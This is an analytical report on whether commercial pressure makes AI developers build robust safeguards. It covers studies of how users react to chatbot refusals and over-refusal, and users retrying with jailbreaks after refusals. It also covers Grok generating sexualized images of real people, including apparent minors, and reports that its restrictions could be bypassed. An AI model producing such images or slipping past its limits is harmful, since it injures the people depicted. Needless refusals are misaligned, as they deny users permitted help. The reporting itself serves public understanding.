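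Governments had more influence on platforms' investment against terrorist content. In December 2016, after pressure from European governments, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints for identifying such content. Advertisers did not pull their ads from YouTube until three months later. Since June 2022, EU law has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue for companies that systematically fail to do so. When Meta loosened its other rules in 2025, it said it would keep using automated systems to detect terrorism and child exploitation.

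Research on Germany's NetzDG law, which from 2017 required large platforms to remove unlawful posts quickly, supports the view that legal duties can change behavior. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, cite one study that found less hateful tweeting about migration and religion afterward, and another that found fewer crimes against refugees in the areas most exposed to its effects.

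Staff pressure achieved less in the best-known case. In June 2020, hundreds of Facebook employees staged a virtual walkout over a post by President Trump about shooting looters, but Zuckerberg left the post up. Trust and safety teams may have won many quieter arguments, but a new owner can easily remove that influence, as Musk's dismissal of thousands of Twitter employees shows.

In 2019, a year before the advertiser boycott, Zuckerberg said Facebook would devote 5% of its revenue, or $3.7 billion, to moderation. This followed scandals over election interference, privacy and Myanmar, so political pressure probably explains more of the spending than lost sales do.

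### Economic models of moderation

A platform may moderate even without outside pressure if its users prefer a less offensive site. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a single platform whose users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. All users enjoy posting and reading, but dislike posts more extreme than their own. If *X* is the most extreme content the platform allows, a user at position *x* gains

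α*x* + *v* − (*X*² − *x*²)/2

where α*x* is the pleasure of posting, *v* is the basic pleasure of reading, and the last term is the displeasure from more extreme posts. People join a free platform if their total is at least zero.

Suppose users get no pleasure from posting (α = 0) and *v* is 0.32. Without moderation, only people at 0.6 or above join, which is 40% of the public. If the platform removes everyone above 0.8, all the others join, and its user base doubles to 80%. A platform that sells advertising earns more from a larger audience, so it would choose this limit. One that sells subscriptions would set the limit at about 0.46 instead. It would have fewer members, but each would pay more because the site would be more pleasant.

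Liu and colleagues find that a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate at all, while one funded by subscriptions moderates more strictly when it does. The business model also affects investment in technology, because more accurate moderation always benefits the subscription platform but can shrink the advertising platform's audience. The advertising platform may therefore prefer an imperfect system. An earlier version, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), adds that moderation makes subscriptions a more attractive business model when users care little about posting.

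Unlike that model, Madio and Quinn's includes advertisers as decision makers. Users join the platform for free and dislike ads, while each advertiser benefits from a larger audience but loses some reputation when unsafe content remains. Stricter moderation reassures advertisers but drives away users who enjoy unsafe content. If users like that content enough and advertisers' reputational losses are small, the platform profits most by not moderating at all.

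Madio and Quinn predict that when moderation is cheap, a platform does more of it as the risk to advertisers' brands grows. When moderation is expensive, the platform does more only up to a point, beyond which it moderates less and cuts its advertising prices. X's turn toward new advertisers somewhat resembles this outcome, although Musk's political views may explain it better than profit does. Madio and Quinn also predict that tougher competition for users tends to make moderation laxer.

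Both models leave harm to outsiders out of the profit calculation. In Madio and Quinn's model, a massacre abroad affects the platform's profit only if it embarrasses advertisers or changes how many users join. This fits Facebook's slow response in Myanmar.

### How far the comparison holds

In Liu and colleagues' model, a subscription platform moderates because members dislike reading one another's posts. AI developers also earn most of their money from subscriptions and usage charges, but nobody else reads the answer in a private conversation with a chatbot. Blocking a request for help with a weapon therefore doesn't make the service more pleasant for other subscribers or let the developer charge them more. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the developer then has no reason to moderate, so their results don't predict strict safeguards or steady investment in better ones. The exception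 is output that users publish, such as the sexualized images that Grok, X's chatbot, produced on the platform.

Privacy also makes failures harder to discover. Campaigners could collect millions of comments about members of Congress because anyone can read them, and British officials could see which videos their ads accompanied. Outsiders cannot sample private chatbot conversations this way. They can test a model, but they learn about actual misuse mainly from the developer, investigators or users who post screenshots. An AI developer therefore has less to fear from public exposure than a social media company with the same failure rate.

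The two industries also need different standards of success. Meta can defend itself by citing the prevalence of hateful conduct because most posts do limited harm. A developer trying to prevent a biological attack cannot rely on an average, since a single capable attacker may be enough to carry one out. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it stopped before they appeared. Blocking 80% of these copies greatly reduced the video's audience. The same rate for requests for help with a weapon would let one in five through.

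Some lessons carry over despite these differences. Customers have more influence when they account for much of a company's revenue and can stay away for a long time, so a brief protest by a few businesses is unlikely to change how an AI developer builds its safeguards. Even a lasting loss of customers may not change a company's behavior if its owner has other priorities or other income. X now belongs to SpaceX, which earned $4.3 billion from its Starlink internet service in the quarter when X's advertising brought in $367 million.

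Companies also tend to fix the specific problem that drew complaints. YouTube's advertisers objected to where their ads appeared, and its stricter rules reduced some creators' advertising income. Madio and Quinn cite research showing that creators responded by putting more effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly. A developer embarrassed by a screenshot of its model's answer can likewise block that kind of answer without making the model harder for an expert to jailbreak.

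Legal duties seem to produce more durable protection than advertiser pressure, but the success against child abuse images may be hard to repeat with AI jailbreak safeguards. Fingerprints identify known files with very few errors, so platforms can block those files with almost no effect on innocent users. Dangerous requests to an AI model, by contrast, can be worded in many new ways and often resemble legitimate research. A law that required equally strict blocking would therefore make models refuse far more legitimate requests, giving developers a stronger commercial reason to resist it.

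## Studies of what refusals cost a provider

Whether robust safeguards are profitable depends partly on how much revenue a developer loses when its model refuses. Developers can check their own cancellation records, but outside researchers mostly have to study reactions that come before a cancellation, such as which of two answers people prefer or whether they keep chatting after a refusal. These studies provide strong evidence that users dislike refusals but much less evidence about lost revenue, and most of the refusals they cover are unrelated to weapons or serious cyberattacks.

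### Votes between two answers

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, using only single-prompt conversations so that each vote concerned one pair of answers. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on a test set.

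The classifier separates ethical refusals, where a model declines because a request seems unsafe, illegal or improper, from technical refusals, where it lacks the information or ability to help. A third category, ethical disclaimers, covers answers that raise an ethical concern but still attempt the task.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
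|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |

Models that often refuse might also write worse answers, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, the length of each answer, and how closely it matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

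The penalty for each ethical refusal is large, but such refusals are rare. A model that gave them at the average rate of 2.7% would lose only about 1 percentage point of its overall win rate (0.027 × 37), which slightly better ordinary answers could make up for.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

Arena visitors always have a second answer to read, while someone who gets a refusal in an ordinary chat can rephrase the request, change the subject or leave. Comparing how many people leave after refusals and after answers can overstate the effect of refusing, because models refuse riskier prompts, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the gap to 3 points.

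To make that adjustment, *RAW* (short for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) uses the randomness in how language models choose their words, which means the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in the next. In one set of logs, GPT-4 Turbo received 10 identical requests for the synopsis of an *Encanto* episode in which a character hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. It refused nine times and complied once. Whether a user got a refusal depended on chance, much as it would in an experiment.

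The method has four steps:

1. An AI judge labels the model's first response in each conversation as a refusal or an answer.
2. Software converts the user's prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and adds a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev keeps only prompts that score above 0.01, a low bar that removes the plainly benign ones.
3. Statistical models estimate *e*, the chance that the chatbot refuses such a prompt, and *m*, the chance that the user writes again if the chatbot answers it.
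4. Kireyev compares what users did with what *m* predicted.

If *Y* is 1 when the user writes again and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect of a refusal is

average of (*Y* − *m*) after refusals − weighted average of (*Y* − *m*) after answers

The first term measures how far users who got refusals fell short of the prediction. The second corrects the prediction if *m* is too high or too low. It gives each answered conversation a weight of *e*/(1 − *e*), so prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse count most.

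For one of the nine users whose *Encanto* request GPT-4 Turbo refused, *m* was 0.293. The user left, which adds −0.293 to the first term. The user who got the synopsis also left, although *m* was 0.371 for that conversation. The prediction was therefore too high there as well, and the correction offsets the first user's departure. A single pair like this is weak evidence. Over all 5,943 refusals in that set of logs, the estimated loss was 13.4 percentage points.

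The estimate depends on the assumption that, among people who send similar prompts, nothing else linked to the refusal affects whether they continue. Subtle differences in wording could make this assumption false. In six of the 13 cases that Kireyev could measure precisely, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, which is reassuring for those six.

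### How many users stopped

Kireyev applied the method to 354,127 conversations with 15 models, in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Some conversations came from a 2023 demonstration site where visitors could try different models. The rest came from WildChat, a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models, and included both general traffic and samples made up entirely of riskier prompts.

The table lists the 13 precise results. The two middle columns are approximate, worked out from figures in Kireyev's analysis of labeling errors.

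| Model and sample | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov. 2023), risky | 28% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b, demo site | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Jan. 2024), risky | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
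| GPT-4o, general | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b, demo site | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o, risky | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o mini, risky | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b, demo site | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, general | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, risky | 2% | 1% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b without chat training, demo site | 8% | 8% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
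| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky | 25% | 33% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

The first seven rows show a clear loss of about 3 to 17 points, which means a refusal stopped between a quarter and a half of the people who would otherwise have written again from doing so.

The other six results don't all mean that users were indifferent to refusals. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, the interval includes a loss of more than 11 points. Almost no users would have continued with GPT-4.1 mini even if it had answered, so refusals could drive very few away. The apparent gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo came mostly from users who kept trying to get the refused content.

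Users who continue after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. Among those who sent a non-empty message after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request, another 20% tried a jailbreak or another form of pressure, and about 10% moved to a new topic. Kireyev therefore regards the measured losses as a lower limit on the loss of satisfied users.

The losses may overstate the damage to a developer's revenue, though. In the three largest samples, both conversations came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the closely matched pairs. Many people who abandoned a conversation after a refusal had evidently made much the same request in another conversation, so they had not left the service.

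Refusals were also uncommon. In the general GPT-4o sample of 14,848 conversations, the model refused 540 of the riskier prompts. A loss of 7.6 points on those means about 41 more people would have continued if it had answered, or roughly 3 in every 1,000 conversations. The interval in the table gives a range of 1 to 5 per 1,000. A developer could ignore a loss this small if the users are casual, but not if they include its heaviest spenders, and the logs contain no information about who pays.

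The strictest models are missing from the 13 results. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. Its losses, and those of any later model with a wide safety margin, could be much larger than the 13 results show.

### Wording, explanations and frequency

A developer can try to keep both its safeguards and its users by writing better refusals. In the Arena votes, an increase of one standard deviation in the length of ethical refusals was associated with a 9-point higher win rate. Refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the prompt gained 1.6 points. Kireyev likewise estimated a loss of 16.6 points after short refusals by GPT-4 Turbo and 9.6 after long ones, although the intervals overlap.

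Unlike the two comparisons above, *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assigned the wording at random. Its 480 American participants each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers gave them a reason for each request, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting jokes to turn into something offensive.

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Explaining the refusal or suggesting a safer topic helped somewhat. Among the alternatives to a full answer, participants preferred partial compliance, a response that gives general information without actionable detail and doesn't disclose that anything was withheld. It lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

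Partial compliance has drawbacks that these ratings don't capture. It works partly by hiding the refusal, so a user with a legitimate need may not realize that the answer is deliberately incomplete. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test whether a determined attacker could assemble something useful from many partial answers.

How often a model refuses may matter as much as how it refuses. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed each of 599 people 18 questions with a system's responses. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, with or without a short reason, depending on the group. People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

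| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when the system refused twice, but the smaller gain when it refused four times could be due to chance. Participants preferred false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

Yet the five groups gave the system similar overall ratings, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again. Only people who strongly disliked uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that never refused, by about 0.4 points. Irritation at one response therefore does not necessarily mean a lost customer. The result is weaker evidence about safeguards, because the system refused for lack of reliable information, and the Arena votes suggest that people resent ethical refusals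 more. The median session also lasted under 17 minutes, and nobody was paying for the service.

Developers don't seem to use the wording that users prefer. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models rarely responded with partial compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds in ways that shift blame onto the user.

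Automated training may be part of the reason. Developers often train models with reward models, AI systems that score answers in place of human raters. Zheng and colleagues tested five of these, along with GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance lowest among the kinds of refusal. Several gave flat refusals the top score when the user had a malicious purpose. A developer that relies on such scores could underestimate how much its refusals annoy people. The AI judges are not necessarily wrong, because participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, and a safeguard that followed their preferences would be useless.

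### Harmful requests and over-refusal

A developer may be glad to lose a user who wants help with a crime, but refusing harmless requests drives away users it wants to keep.

Pasch ran every Arena prompt that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest often involved things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, whereas refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Voters seem to have been more forgiving when the request was plainly bad, though part of the difference may be because the competing model was more likely to refuse a flagged prompt too.

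In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, participants with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those with a benign one. The two results are compatible. The requests looked innocent, so a refusal would have seemed uncalled for, and the participants were acting out motives the researchers had assigned them.

Voters also distinguished between kinds of flagged content. Refusals won 15% of the time when the prompt sought help with illegal activity, but only 5% when it was sexual or violent. The figure for sexual prompts is uncertain because there were only 42 of them, compared with 234 violent prompts and 443 about illegal activity. If the pattern holds, many of the refusals that protect a developer from embarrassment are also the ones its users resent most, while refusals to help with crimes bother them less.

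The 3-to-17-point losses found in the chat logs mix justified refusals with over-refusals and ordinary failures. The *Encanto* request met Kireyev's threshold for a risky prompt, and the AI judge also counted some refusals that cited a lack of ability instead of safety.

The most robust safeguards target requests about biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, and none of these studies measures refusals of those requests separately. A classifier that blocked only those requests would hardly affect the people in these logs. Any lost business would come mainly from biologists and security professionals whose legitimate requests resemble the blocked ones, and they could react much more or less strongly than someone denied a violent story.

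### From annoyance to lost customers

Refusals reduce a developer's market share only if users can get what they want elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, study this with a discrete choice model, a statistical method that uses people's choices to infer how much they value each feature of the options. Using Arena votes, they estimate how users trade off answer quality against the chance of a refusal, and whether users submit safe or risky prompts.

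Research has found that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. As an invented example, suppose a proprietary model's answers are worth 10 to a user and an open-source model's are worth 7. The proprietary model is clearly better for safe prompts. But if it answers only half of risky prompts, it is worth an average of 5 on those, while an open-source model that answers 90% of them is worth 6.3.

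Kireyev and Vitorino also predict that uniform moderation rules could increase the market share of proprietary developers. If both models in the example had to refuse half of risky prompts, the proprietary model would win there too, with a value of 5 against 3.5. A strict developer could therefore profit from a law that bound its competitors. Such a law would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove their refusal training.

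These market shares are predictions based on votes by Arena users, who pay nothing and take no risk when they choose one model over another. A paying customer may tolerate occasional refusals from a model that writes better code, or may subscribe to a second service for the requests the first refuses.

None of the studies tracks whether account holders cancel or switch after a refusal. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot as indirect evidence that failures can drive people away. In that study, about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single unproductive exchange, and 90% came after three or fewer. Those figures leave out customers who had the same experience and stayed, and a bank's chatbot usually fails for reasons unrelated to safety.

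The logs are also old for this field. They end in July 2025, and the newest model in them is GPT-4.1 mini. They predate Claude Fable 5, which has a wide safety margin, and developers' more recent attempts to advertise fewer refusals.

Businesses may react differently from the hobbyists and testers who fill these datasets. A bank may welcome a model that declines anything unusual, while a role-play app could lose its audience. Deployers generally can't adjust the refusal training of a model they rent, so those who are dissatisfied have to switch suppliers, which also changes quality, speed and price. They can measure the problem cheaply, though, since Kireyev's method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations and needs only their own logs. Robustness is much harder for deployers to check, so they are likely to know more about what refusals cost them than about what refusals prevent.

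## Product decisions that sell permissiveness

Since users dislike refusals, a developer can try to win customers by refusing less. This doesn't have to weaken its safeguards. A chatbot that writes erotica for adults could still refuse every request for a sexual image of a real person, even from a skilled attacker, while one with strict rules could fail against the first jailbreak someone tries. A permissive product is therefore evidence of weak robustness only if the company also fails to enforce its remaining limits.

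### How xAI sold Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sold permissiveness more openly than any other large developer. When it announced its Grok chatbot in November 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It later added a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, covers events inside xAI in 2025 and draws on internal documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Musk pushed for higher usage and promoted a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI had originally told staff labeling training data to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by summer 2025. It also released AI companions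 instructed to hold users' attention through jealousy and sexual talk.

For most of that year, xAI's safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens in similar roles. The team's job included preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, so the shortage affected more than sexual content. X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that the image tools could produce illegal pictures of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly compared uploads with known illegal images and could not recognize newly generated ones.

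In December 2025, xAI built its image editor into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter another person's photo, and the result appeared in public. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained shortly beforehand about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation.

### The images of real people

Users began asking Grok to undress people in photos, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images from December 29 to January 8, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The research group AI Forensics examined a sample from December 25 to January 1. Just over half of it showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

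Indicator noticed that adult performers were asking Grok to undress pictures of themselves to attract attention, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims. This does not excuse the images of children or the many altered photos of women who had not consented.

Musk said that Grok was designed to refuse anything illegal and that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produced unexpected results. But most users needed only a short request in plain words, not a jailbreak. xAI did not block edits that put real adults in revealing clothing until mid-January, so those images resulted largely from its permissive policy. The images of children broke the rule Musk described, which xAI failed to enforce.

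Grok's safeguards therefore failed to meet even the reputation-adequate standard. xAI had received warnings and could have afforded a larger safety team, so its managers apparently either feared embarrassment less or valued growth more than the theory assumes.

### What made xAI change course

X first blamed its users. Its safety account said people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same penalties as people who uploaded it, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself. On January 9, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for abuse.

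Ofcom opened a formal investigation three days later. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*), and in serious cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw. California's attorney general and the European Commission also began investigations, and some countries blocked Grok altogether. On January 14, xAI announced wider restrictions that also applied to subscribers.

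Apple exerted a different kind of pressure, which became public only later. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a January 30 letter from Apple to three US senators. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its rules and had asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected xAI's first update as insufficient. It then judged that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, and warned it could remove the Grok app. It approved a later version.

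This was partly market pressure, because Apple is a private company and was enforcing its own rules, though lawmakers and campaigners had demanded that it act. Apple also checked a repair before accepting it, which ordinary customers rarely do, but the repairs still left gaps.

| Change | What it restricted | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 9: subscribers only | Free image generation through Grok on X | Subscribers could still make the images, and the separate Grok app stayed free |
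| January 14: limits for everyone on X | Editing photos of real people into revealing clothing through Grok's public account | The chatbot still complied with private requests |
| App version that Apple approved | Enough for Apple to consider it substantially improved | NBC News found that some restrictions could still be bypassed |

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading clothed photos of themselves or colleagues. Grok often produced sexualized versions even after they told it the person had not consented, according to Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*.

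The company thus dealt with the public account before the private chatbot, as a company would if it mainly wanted to keep the pictures out of public view. A company trying to reduce harm might also start there, since a picture posted on X can reach millions of people, but it would have less reason to leave private requests unblocked.

xAI then advertised for more safety staff. One post involved building systems to detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and another involved handling requests from the police. It also recruited for the team responsible for major harms, so the scandal may have led to some protection beyond the harm that caused it. Job advertisements cannot establish how much, and whether Grok now resists jailbreaks about weapons is a matter for attack tests.

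The legal consequences have been slow. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October 2026. The European Commission had not finished its own by December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined the three annual risk reports that EU law requires from X. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk.

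### What happened to Grok's users

Grok gained users while the scandal over sexualized images was in the news. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm Apptopia. Aigazine, a minor site, reports Similarweb's estimates, and Social Media Today summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that gives AppMagic's.

| Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
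|---|---|---|---|
| US market share (Apptopia) | 14% | 17.8% | – |
| Monthly app users (Similarweb) | 47 million | 60 million | – |
| App downloads (Similarweb) | 11 million | 16 million | – |
| App downloads (AppMagic) | – | more than 20 million | 8.3 million |

Reuters' January market shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so they probably leave out every other chatbot. That would explain why Fortune, also using Apptopia data, gives a different share for Grok, 15.2%.

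Grok was already growing before the scandal. Its monthly users increased 14% from November to December. If that rate had continued, it would have had about 53 million users in January instead of 60 million. On that assumption, roughly half of January's increase would have happened anyway.

Permissiveness may not explain the other half. In December xAI had put the image editor in front of all of X's users, and Musk was promoting a new model. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, thinks cross-promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) gives sexual content a larger role. Google's Gemini also gained a lot of market share over the year without a comparable sexual mode, so a chatbot could grow in other ways.

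Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the January 9 restriction applied to Grok on X but left the separate app free. Some people who downloaded the app that month may therefore have done so because of the new limit on X.

The later fall is also hard to interpret. Social Media Today connects it to the decision to restrict some functions to paying users, which would mean that free image generation had attracted many of the January downloads. But downloads would also have fallen as public attention faded. Downloads also don't show how many people keep using an app. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, still reported 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March, but that total includes people who use Grok inside X, so it cannot be compared with Similarweb's count of app users.

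The evidence does rule out a large, immediate loss of users. Most of the people harmed were not choosing whether to subscribe to Grok, and the people making the images presumably liked the feature.

### Whether permissiveness paid

X and Grok subscriptions brought in $365 million more in 2025 than in 2024, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). That increase is a rough upper limit on what the looser rules could have added to subscription income that year. The amount is probably much smaller, because about 4.4 million of the 6.3 million paying subscribers had bought X's premium service, which includes other features. The scandal began at the very end of 2025, so we can learn little from the figure about the images themselves.

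Later results are even less useful for estimating what permissiveness earned, because it can't be separated from the rest of SpaceX's AI revenue. That revenue rose more than ninefold to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but KSL reports in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* that most of it came from renting computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX also credited the growth to its purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and to wider use of Grok.

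Zeff and Dave (2026) reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that SpaceX set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. This is more than the growth in subscription revenue in 2025. However, the reserve also covers other disputes, and the final amount could be higher or lower.

Even if the full $500 million went to victims, xAI's owners might not regard it as a large sum. It is 0.2% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it bought the company, while the scandal was still in the news. Musk controlled both companies, so the market did not set that price independently. Outside investors could judge for themselves a few months later, when SpaceX listed Grok's permissive modes among the risks in its filing to sell shares to the public.

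Advertisers had less influence than they might have had a few years earlier, because many of the most cautious had already left X. Zeff and Dave reported in May that the AI division's sales of advertising, data and subscriptions were growing, though too slowly for the division to become profitable soon. Some brands may have left because of the images, but not enough to reverse that growth.

The scandal may well have cost xAI more than the images earned. Even then, a company would have only a limited reason to improve its safeguards, because courts and regulators impose most of the cost, they do so late, and the amount is small compared with what investors hope the company will be worth.

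### OpenAI's plan for erotica

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The plan made OpenAI's policy more permissive but still required the company to keep minors out.

OpenAI had trouble restricting the erotica to adults. Its system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). If the system mistook minors for adults at that rate, more than 100,000 of every million underage users would have had access to the erotica without attempting a jailbreak.

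OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice, then put it on indefinite hold in March 2026 after employees, advisers and investors objected (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). One adviser warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

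Axios connects the investors' worries to Grok. If that is right, the scandal affected a competitor's product faster than it fixed Grok. Financial pressure would also have stopped a risky product before any customer used it, a stronger effect than advertisers ever had at Facebook.

Competition may also explain why OpenAI dropped erotica. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in the same week, and TechSpot reports that it gave the same reason for both decisions, that it needed to concentrate on other products. If it was short of computing power and management time, it might have dropped erotica even without the trouble Grok caused.

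The erotica feature never launched, so it earned nothing, and the only harm to OpenAI was wasted work and some embarrassment. Dropping it kept one risky use out of ChatGPT but did not make the model harder to jailbreak. Investors who object to erotica can easily imagine that harm making front-page news, but their objection is not evidence that they would pay for better protection against a skilled attacker seeking help with a weapon.

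### Fewer refusals as an advertised improvement

Developers with stricter rules also advertise that their models refuse less. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it claimed 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the previous model. Two months later, Meta announced that its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. These claims concern harmless or merely controversial requests, so a developer could make them truthfully while strengthening its safeguards against requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

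OpenAI changed its training method partly for this purpose. Its earlier models learned to answer fully if a request was acceptable and refuse otherwise. That works badly when the same question could come from a student or a criminal. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a method that trains the model to give the most helpful answer it can without including dangerous content.

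As a simplified example of how this changes the model's behavior, suppose each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and training rewards the product of the two. The scores below are invented for a question about a hazardous chemical.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
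| General explanation with safety advice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training makes the model more likely to give the general explanation. The user gets something useful, and the developer avoids both a dangerous answer and an annoying refusal. This resembles the partial compliance that participants preferred in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, although with a safe completion, the model can openly tell the user what it has left out.

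OpenAI reported in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that safe-completion training, which judges the model's answer, made its models more helpful and safer, especially on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. When the models did fail, their answers tended to be less dangerous. Judging the answer also helps against attackers, because a harmless-sounding excuse doesn't make dangerous instructions safer. But the training relies on an accurate judgment of what is dangerous, and a patient attacker might still combine several general answers. OpenAI also ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent attack would be.

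Safe completions are the best example of a commercial incentive to refuse less leading to a better safeguard. Customers notice when they get more answers, which gave OpenAI a reason to develop a method that distinguishes harmful content more precisely. But a method that only answered more questions would have satisfied the same incentive, so the improvement in safety depended on OpenAI also choosing to measure and reward safety.

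No one can tell how many customers the change attracted, because GPT-5 introduced new abilities, prices and features at the same time. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT's share of US chatbot use fell from 80.9% in January 2025 to 52.9% a year later. Fewer refusals did not prevent this loss to competitors, but ChatGPT might have lost even more without them.

### Uncensored models as competition

People who want a model that never refuses can download open-weight models modified for this purpose. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj found thousands of them. The modified models tested complied with unsafe requests far more often than the originals, and a few providers accounted for most of the downloads.

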